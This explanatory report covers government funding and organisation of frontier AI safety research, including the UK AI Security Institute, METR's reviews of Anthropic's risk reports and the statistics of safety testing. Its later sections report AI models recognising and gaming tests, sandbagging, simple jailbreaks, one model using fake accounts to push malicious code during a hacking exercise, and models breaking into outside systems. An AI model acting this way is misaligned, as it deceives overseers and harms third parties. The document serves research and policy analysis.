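# How governments fund and organise research on frontier AI safety, and how its evidence informs policy

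## What governments promised and the basic ideas

Frontier AI safety research studies the harms that the most capable AI systems could cause and ways to prevent them. AI companies do much of this research. Since 2023 governments have also paid for it, set up institutes to carry it out, and tried to use the results when they make rules. Their common starting point is the Bletchley Declaration. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. New Zealand joined a year later.

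*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is mostly general, but near the end the governments promised to identify the risks that concerned them all, to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of those risks, and to keep it current as capabilities grew. They also promised to build "risk-based policies" in their own countries in light of what they found. To serve both aims, they resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" that would give policymakers the best science available. The policies are supposed to rest on the shared understanding, which the network is supposed to produce.

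The text leaves out almost everything that would turn these promises into a programme. It includes no sum of money, and the closest it comes to a budget is a mention of "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research" in a list of what national policies should include. It also creates no new institution. The governments planned to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", and they gave the research network no secretariat, host or membership rules. The only date is 2024, when the governments hoped to meet again. Nobody took on a duty to share data. The governments only "encourage" companies and others to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, and such plans are much less informative than test results. The text does not cover what governments should tell each other about their own findings.

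The Declaration is probably this vague partly because so many governments had to agree to it. A government can hardly break such a vague commitment, so the only way to judge the Declaration is by what each government did afterwards.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records some firmer commitments made at the summit outside the Declaration. All the countries present welcomed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of countries and the leading companies agreed on a plan for testing new models before release. Those countries committed to state-led evaluation and safety research, though only "depending on their circumstances", and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. A week later, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers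 told Parliament that those attending also had a "shared ambition to invest in public sector AI capability", but gave no figure for the investment.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing software and answering scientific questions. The UK's Government Office for Science used almost the same definition in October 2023, when the term mainly covered very large neural networks of the type behind chatbots (GO-Science, 2023). The Declaration also covers specialised systems that could do comparable harm.

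The definition is relative, so the models it covers change over time. A model at the frontier in November 2023 has long since been overtaken, and findings about it may not hold for its successors. A government that wants to understand frontier risks therefore has to keep paying to repeat the same kinds of study.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the UK government's institute, adopts a broad working definition of safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. Under this definition, safety research includes measuring what a model can do, checking whether those measurements are sound, working out why the model behaves as it does, and building safeguards.

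An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers might check whether a model can guide a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure (a capability) or whether it deceives the people supervising it (a tendency). They also attack its safeguards to learn what people can make it do, and successful attacks can be very simple. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the report that governments welcomed at Bletchley, describes research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got round a model's safety training. The UK government said in the founding paper that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test. A good result means that the testers found no problem using the methods and time they had.

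The evidence base is the set of findings, along with their known limits, that a government can use when deciding how to manage a risk. The definition includes the limits because a minister who knows only the headline result of a test cannot tell how far to rely on it.

Risk-based policy means rules whose strictness depends on how likely and how severe a harm is. For example, the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), divides medicines into three legal classes in its guidance *Medicines*. Anyone can buy general sales list medicines in a corner shop. Pharmacy medicines are available only where a pharmacist is present, and prescription-only medicines need a prescription from an authorised health professional. MHRA guidance for retailers also limits ordinary shops to packs of 16 painkiller tablets, while pharmacies may sell packs of up to 32 under a pharmacist's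 supervision. It is illegal to sell more than 100 tablets of paracetamol or aspirin in one transaction. The tablets are the same, but the rules vary with the harm a purchase could do and whether a professional is there to ask questions.

This system works because of how it handles evidence. A company that wants looser controls on its medicine has to bring good evidence about the risk to the public, such as clinical studies or a long record of use. A medicine whose effects still need investigation stays on prescription, so the MHRA has a cautious rule to follow when it does not know enough.

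The Declaration has no such rule for frontier AI, though some people at Bletchley wanted one. According to the chair's summary, participants discussed requiring developers to prove a model is safe before deploying it, with a presumption that it is otherwise dangerous, and left the idea to later summits. A government that adopted the idea would have much less evidence than a medicines regulator, which can draw on clinical trials and years of use. It would face what Bengio's team call the evidence dilemma, a choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence while exposed to harm.

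### The risks in question

Frontier risks fall roughly into three groups. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as running scams, breaking into computer systems or developing biological weapons. Loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Wider social effects, such as job losses and a weakening of people's own judgement, arise from mass use even when no one intends harm and nothing malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same scheme, but they group loss of control with ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, under malfunctions.

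Governments have never fully agreed on which group of risks matters most. In the Declaration's passage on frontier AI, they stressed misuse and control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. At the summit, some participants argued that AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality were an equally urgent threat. The evidence is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A government that funded research only on well-documented harms would neglect the risks it understands least.

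### Why governments would pay

AI companies are rich, employ many of the relevant experts, and have the models, so it is fair to ask why taxpayers should also fund safety research.

Economists call something a public good if it benefits people whether or not they paid for it. As a result, markets supply too little of it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) traces the concept to economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 work and gives the two standard conditions: one person's use of the good leaves no less for others, and keeping non-payers out is prohibitively costly. Street lighting meets both conditions, and so does published knowledge.

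In an invented example, a study of how to detect deception in AI models costs £10 million, and its result is worth £3 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain £30 million, so the study is well worth doing. But a company that paid for it alone would lose £7 million, while the others would get the result for free. In general, research that costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* companies is worth doing whenever *nb* is greater than *c*, but a single company will pay for it only if *b* is greater than *c*. Companies acting alone will not fund research that meets the first condition but not the second. This calculation also leaves out the public, who would bear many of the harms and whose losses do not appear in any company's accounts.

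*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that countries can free-ride in the same way. It also describes an exception, taken from the economist Mancur Olson, in which an actor with enough at stake may gain from providing a public good even if nobody else contributes. This may help explain why the UK began spending before there was any agreement to share the cost.

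There is limited evidence that competition erodes safety in the AI industry, although people often make the argument confidently. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) drew on studies of other industries, where firms in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety if fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong. AI meets those conditions, but direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) has since modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. In the model, competition generally leads the product companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the model provider may spend too little because it does not receive the full value of the safety it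 creates. This theoretical result suggests that "competition erodes safety" is too simple, and that any shortfall is likely to be at the companies that build the underlying models, where frontier research happens.

The public-good argument has limits as well. Companies have a commercial reason to do some safety work, since customers prefer a model that does not invent facts. Blomquist and colleagues note that computing power, funding and specialist talent are not public goods, even if the knowledge they produce is. Some safety work also makes models more capable, and a government may not want to give that part away. The case for public funding is strongest for exploratory research with high initial costs and widely spread benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reaches much the same view and calls public grants essential for such work, though it adds that compulsory insurance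 could also make companies pool money for it. *Expert Survey* (2025) suggests that areas such as supply chain security, which the experts surveyed rated as important but hard to make progress on, may need the large, long-term investments that governments usually provide. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that companies also have commercial reasons to neglect research on the harms their products do after release.

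All of this supports public money for research. It does not show that the state should test models itself, since a government could simply write cheques to universities. For that step the UK government relied on two further arguments, and its founding paper for the AI Safety Institute is the first official statement of them at length. (The institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, as Ilott and Leung, two of its leaders, note in *Our First Year*. AISI stands for both names below.)

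One argument is that companies have an interest in the results of their own tests. A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The founding paper makes the more exact claim that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, with no common standard of quality, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Those results may have been right, but a government that sees only the published summary cannot distinguish a company that tests its model honestly and well from a careless one.

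The other argument is that testers need secret knowledge. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are difficult and which pieces of information are dangerous, and states keep much of that knowledge classified. AI companies cannot easily check their tests against it, so the argument seems right on that point. The UK government went further and concluded that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. That is too strong, because companies do test for these dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

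The founding paper gave AISI three jobs: to evaluate advanced systems, to do basic safety research that industry and academia were not doing, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The third was needed because competition law and worries about intellectual property can prevent companies from sharing safety information directly. The government started with £100 million and expected to continue annual funding for the rest of the decade if the need remained.

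It also set firm limits on AISI, which is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. Sunak defended doing research before legislating by asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". That argument is reasonable, but a government could go on making it indefinitely, because frontier AI keeps changing and may never be fully understood.

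### From money to a decision

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help an untrained person through a key step in making a dangerous pathogen. It must first pay for researchers and computers. The researchers then design an experiment, perhaps comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not. They need access to the model, preferably before its release, and only the company can give it. They must share their result with the people who need it, though some details may be too dangerous to publish. Other experts then assess the result alongside everything else they know about the risk. Finally, a minister, regulator or legislature decides what to do, if anything.

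The chain can fail at any of these points. A well-funded team learns little without access to the model, and a sound result cannot inform anyone else's policy if it is kept secret. Under the arrangements of November 2023, almost every handover depended on goodwill. The companies had pledged access to their models, and the UK government planned to set up its information-sharing channels "on a voluntary basis". Bengio's group was to assess the science without recommending any policy. The government would then decide its own policy, and the Declaration did not oblige it to act on what it had learned.

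## Why evidence about frontier risks is hard to obtain

Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments therefore face an evidence dilemma, in which waiting leaves society exposed but acting too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules.

Several of the obstacles to obtaining evidence do not go away with time, and some are getting worse. A government therefore cannot rely on funding studies, accepting some risk for a few years and then legislating. Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing before release became harder between their 2025 and 2026 reports.

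### What gets in the way

The harms people fear most from frontier AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control, have no record of past cases like the one insurers use to price car accidents. Researchers therefore split a possible catastrophe into steps and study the steps they can. For example, they can check whether a model gives correct laboratory instructions and whether a novice can follow them. Other steps are much harder to study. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want biological or chemical weapons. An estimate for the whole chain is therefore uncertain too, however good the work on the other steps.

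Models also change faster than researchers can study them. In the 2026 report, which covers research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues say that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was considering whether Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, could run research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) thought it probably could not do so fully and reliably. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the tasks under consideration had become much longer within a few months.

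Findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability go out of date faster than findings that it has one. A model's successors are usually more capable, so they can probably do anything dangerous that it can, but its inability to do something is only weak evidence that they will be unable to do it.

When a model fails a test, this shows only that the testers did not find the ability they were looking for. Results depend on how testers word the task, which tools they provide and how much computing power the model may use while answering. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including extra computing power at the time of use. A model that fails a test may therefore pass it six months later with better software around it. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's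 *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation the possibility that the company's models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use during training without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues say it has become more common for models to make this distinction and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage people's work. METR saw a risk that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the company's alignment assessment, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers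 intend. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

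The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system performs in tests and how it behaves in real use. It can arise even when a model behaves consistently, because test conditions differ from real ones. Test tasks tend to have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, while real work is messier. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes this criticism of an early and much-cited METR study of the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR had scored the longer tasks for messiness, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, so the figure doesn't show what current models can do, but it does show how much a headline result can depend on the choice of tasks.

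In that case the tests made the models look more useful than they were, but tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Testers may have a few days with a model, while a determined criminal has months, can try thousands of times and combine the model with other tools. A government therefore cannot correct for the evaluation gap by adjusting every result up or down by a fixed amount.

Finally, companies hold much of the data, including how they trained a model, how people use it and what went wrong inside the company. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on the company for information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business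 days of access. An outside body that works this way can spot weak reasoning but has few ways to discover that a company has left something out. Some governments have begun to require disclosure by law.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose testers put a model through *n* independent trials and it never misbehaves. Let *p* be the chance that it misbehaves in any one trial. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, the testers look for the value at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

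(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean trials rule out a failure rate above about 3%, and a thousand rule out a rate above about 0.3%. Testers need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

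Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. A service handling ten million requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day, which could be tolerable if a failure means a rude answer, but not if it means help with a weapon. To be confident of less than one expected failure over a given number of real uses, testers need to run about three times that many trials without a single failure.

The same rule, applied to years instead of trials, shows that the absence of a catastrophe so far proves little. The three years since the Bletchley summit rule out only a rate above about one catastrophe a year, which is higher than anyone was predicting.

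These are the best cases, because the rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times, for 30,000 trials. If the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, they have only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100. The effective number of trials is usually somewhere between 300 and 30,000. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With *k* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 900. Testers have to assume a value for *ρ* when they have seen no failures, because they cannot tell whether failures cluster without any failures to examine.

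The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the scenarios cover 99% of what users do, and nobody has tested the other 1%. The model could fail every time there, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate stays slightly above 1 in 100, however many more trials the testers run on the 99%.

A model's ability to recognise tests has a similar effect. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *d* of them, only the remaining trials provide information, so the bound becomes 3 divided by *n*(1 − *d*). If the model recognises 99% of tests, 30,000 clean trials give the same bound as 300 would if it recognised none. If it recognises all of them, the trials put no limit on how it behaves elsewhere.

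The bound applies only to the model that the testers studied. Ex­tending it to the next model would mean assuming that the two behave alike, which is what the testers need to find out. Repeating the tests takes a lot of work. If someone spends five minutes reading the record of each trial, 30,000 trials take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Software can do much of the reading, but then the result also depends on how often the software misses a failure.

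Testing is still useful, because a single failure can prove that a model can do something, or sometimes will. The arithmetic applies to results that show no failures, which companies and ministers most want to rely on.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Capability tests can show what a model can do without showing the limits of its ability. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. These successes set a minimum for the model's ability, but METR could not set a maximum and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It relied instead on the general trend in AI progress and a little extra information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the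 abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Capability tests also do not show whether a model will use an ability without being asked.

Researchers need evidence of how models behave. AISI, the UK's state AI institute, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

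Nine in 43 is 21%, and if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. So the behaviour was not a one-off under those conditions. The figure cannot be applied to ordinary users, who have the safeguards on and mostly want other things. It also does not show why the model acted as it did. Newer Claude models behaved better, but AISI found that their output also mentioned more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Under either explanation the model would behave well in this test, so repeating it would not show which is right.

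Evidence of past harm does not depend on whether a test is realistic. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company found relevant transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other incidents as serious.

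Incidents like these prove that something can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. The count depends on where people look, and one of the four went unnoticed for about seven months. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs that justified a second look, and in most of the others the model probably had no chance to reach a real system. A record of past harm also reveals little about a kind of harm that has never occurred.

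Evidence about safeguards is limited because a safeguard can pass its tests and still not be working where it matters. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen a model's use for dangerous content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security content, the company also retroactively changed one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk for the worse. A laboratory test can show that a filter stops the attacks the testers tried, but not that it will stop an attack nobody has thought of or that the company is running it everywhere it should be.

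### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic tried to combine all these kinds of evidence into one judgement. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. One of its main subjects is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, up from its previous rating of "very low", according to ai.rud.is.

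Anthropic built the argument from eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about will probably do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. It bases the last claim on four further arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but the company combines them to reach "very unlikely".

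That step is sound if the arguments are independent. Two independent checks that each miss a problem one time in five will both miss it only one time in 25. But if both miss problems for the same reasons, the chance stays at one in five. Some overlap seems likely here, because experience with earlier models comes partly from the same sort of assessment as the current results. A model's ability to recognise tests could therefore weaken both. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

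Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the alignment training or safeguards had worked. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

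These conclusions are compatible. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan poses little risk of one, whatever its tendencies. But a "low" rating that depends on limited capabilities holds only while those capabilities stay limited. By the time the review came out on 20 October, METR had assessed Mythos 5.1, a newer model than any the report covered. The premise that capabilities are limited, which the rating rests mainly on, is also getting harder to check, since METR's tests in June could not set a maximum for Mythos 5's software abilities.

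METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports relied on similar support. In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities. In its March 2026 review of Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By the rule of three, five weeks without a major incident, for example, would rule out only rates above three such incidents per five weeks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of an Anthropic report, on the automation of research. It found that the company's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it that the risk was "very low", though later evidence supported the rating. The reviewers have so far agreed more readily with the company's overall conclusions than with its arguments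 for them.

The October review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But they checked the company's reasoning rather than its models, so their agreement that risk was low is weak independent confirmation. With fuller access, they might have resolved some of their criticisms or found more.

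A few weeks later METR, which had been given much greater access, published two assessments of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public cannot check much of the evidence behind this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. That may well be a good reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risk. METR and Anthropic's own researchers could see the redacted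 evidence, but were very unsure how to interpret it.

Cotra concludes that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather see outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the conclusions. This seems right for governments too. A minister told only that a company and its reviewers both rated a risk "low" would not learn why they chose that rating or how soon it might stop being true, which are the most useful parts of the review.

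### The case for measuring marginal risk

Some researchers think it is a mistake to pay so much attention to hidden abilities and unprecedented disasters. They want governments to assess marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines, textbooks and older software. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging openly released models this way. They found that, for several kinds of misuse, existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

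Marginal risk is a useful measure because a model adds little risk by reciting a dangerous fact that is already on the first page of a web search. A test without a comparison group would count this as a danger. Researchers can also measure marginal risk now, in experiments that compare novices who have only the internet with novices who also have the model.

Such experiments need to be fairly large. If 4 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 10 of another 100 succeed with the model as well, the difference is six percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13. The model may have more than tripled the success rate or made no difference. Researchers would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points. A government could easily afford an experiment of that size.

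But marginal risk depends on the baseline. If evaluators compare each new model only with the previous one, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows. For example, ten releases that each add two percentage points to a novice's chance of success add 20 points in total. Governments can avoid this problem by comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well, such as what people could do before any of these models existed. Marginal risk is also a better measure for misuse than for loss of control, because no older tool could have escaped human supervision in the same way.

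Critics also reasonably object to claims that no test could refute. If a model's good behaviour can always be explained by its recognising the test, no result can be reassuring. Researchers can partly address this by training a model to misbehave in secret and checking whether testers who haven't been told about the misbehaviour can find it. This gives a measured detection rate instead of a suspicion, though planted problems may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

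They also complain that money and attention spent on speculative risks are not available for harms that people are already suffering. The International AI Safety Report provides some support for this. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on emerging risks, partly because other bodies were to cover the wider effects. However, some harms that would once have counted as speculative have now been documented, including a model breaking into a third party's systems during a test in the incidents of 2026.

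The documented harms are not well measured either. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. A government that followed the critics' advice to prioritise these harms would still need to fund work to measure them.

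## State institutes that test AI and study its risks

A government needs staff who can test AI models if it does not want to depend on companies' accounts of them. The UK built a research laboratory inside a ministry to do this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

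### A laboratory inside a ministry

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has no separate legal existence, and no Act of Parliament sets out its duties. Ministers were therefore able to set it up quickly and rename it without a vote, and they could close it in the same way. Government reorganisations also affect it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety, is by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees a new department of the same name. AISI's website, however, still lists DSIT as its parent department.

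The institute grew fast. According to AISI's progress reports, it had hired 23 researchers by February 2024 and had a technical team of more than 30 by May. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had over 100 technical staff, who had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

AISI has so far been able to hire top technical talent, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, even though AI companies pay much more than the civil service. Its staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a headcount does not show how long people stay, and someone who leaves after a year takes a lot of knowledge of the tests with them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says access to talent and companies' voluntary cooperation are the two things that have made AISI's work possible, and wants the government to protect both.

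After the initial £100 million, AISI moved to a yearly budget. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The last four years total £240 million, which matches the figure Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported from the government's 2025 settlement. DSIT described this as enough to maintain current operations, but inflation would reduce what a flat budget can buy. At 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. Testing is also becoming more expensive, because models solve harder tasks when given more computing power, which evaluators have to pay for.

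On 24 October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers or which sum it adds to, though this is presumably the £240 million. If AISI spends the £120 million over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Spread over ten years, the same money would add only £12 million a year.

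The package also pays for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but the state lab will still rely on two companies whose models AISI tests.

### From "safety" to "security"

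AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, explains how the institute chooses its subjects. It favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make much worse, and that a government body is best placed to work on. On that basis AISI settled on six areas:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific ability that could also help someone do harm
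- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems that escape human oversight
- the resilience of society as AI spreads
- AI's power to manipulate or deceive people

Two other teams work across all six areas. The first tries to make the measurements more rigorous, and the second tries to get the best possible performance out of the models being tested.

AISI wrote this agenda a few months after changing its name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had said that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and critics worried that it would drop everything except national security. Since the change, however, AISI has published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, flatter their users, or admit to being AI when asked. It has also continued to study loss of control, for example by testing whether models would sabotage safety research.

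However, the critics were right that something was lost. None of the six areas covers discrimination by AI systems, such as unfair decisions about jobs or loans, so a government that shares the worries about equality raised at Bletchley will have to get its evidence elsewhere. Security work also involves more secrecy. AISI left its work on dual-use science out of the agenda and said it could not publish the full scope of its methods.

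### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI has explained its cyber tests in some detail, so they are the easiest to follow.

Testing a model before release begins with an agreement with its developer. DSIT says AISI has access agreements with the major developers, but these are voluntary and AISI cannot compel anyone to honour them. This lack of power is the most common criticism of the institute, and events in 2026 strengthened it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a Politico report from September that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. METR had only ten business days with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, so an interruption that long could take up an entire testing period.

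Companies have some selfish reasons to cooperate with AISI. Its red team, which attacks safeguards, finds weaknesses that developers would prefer to fix before criminals find them. In February 2026, the team announced an automated method for producing jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) that works even against the best-defended systems. But this benefit does little to secure a company's cooperation when its own government tells it to wait. AISI can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them.

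AISI next chooses which risks to focus on, working with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies to identify ways AI could cause serious damage, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or profitable crime on a much larger scale. The researchers then work out which abilities a model would need in each scenario, and how much expertise a person would need to draw them out.

They turn these abilities into tasks. By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests, covering skills such as finding vulnerabilities, gathering intelligence and writing malware. The tasks get harder in steps, up to roughly the level of a human expert. Short tasks show whether a model has each skill, but a real attack needs many skills in sequence. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to work its way through.

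The design of a test depends on the question it is meant to answer. To find out whether models would help with crime, AISI and other government bodies wrote a set of requests for technical advice on offences such as embezzlement. The researchers reworded or repeated the requests to make a larger set, ran them on several models, and used another language model to grade each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The grades measure whether the models give substantial help, not how much harm the advice would do. AISI acknowledges that the tests used only text and single requests, whereas a real criminal could ask follow-up questions.

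A model may fail an automated test only because it lacked help, so AISI also uses what it calls expert probing. Specialists in cybersecurity and AI work directly with the model to find the upper limit of its abilities and the minimum human input an AI agent needs to complete a task. AISI finds that this gives a better picture of what a sophisticated attacker could do. In 2026 it also reported that raising the usual caps on an agent's computing power changes both the agent's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

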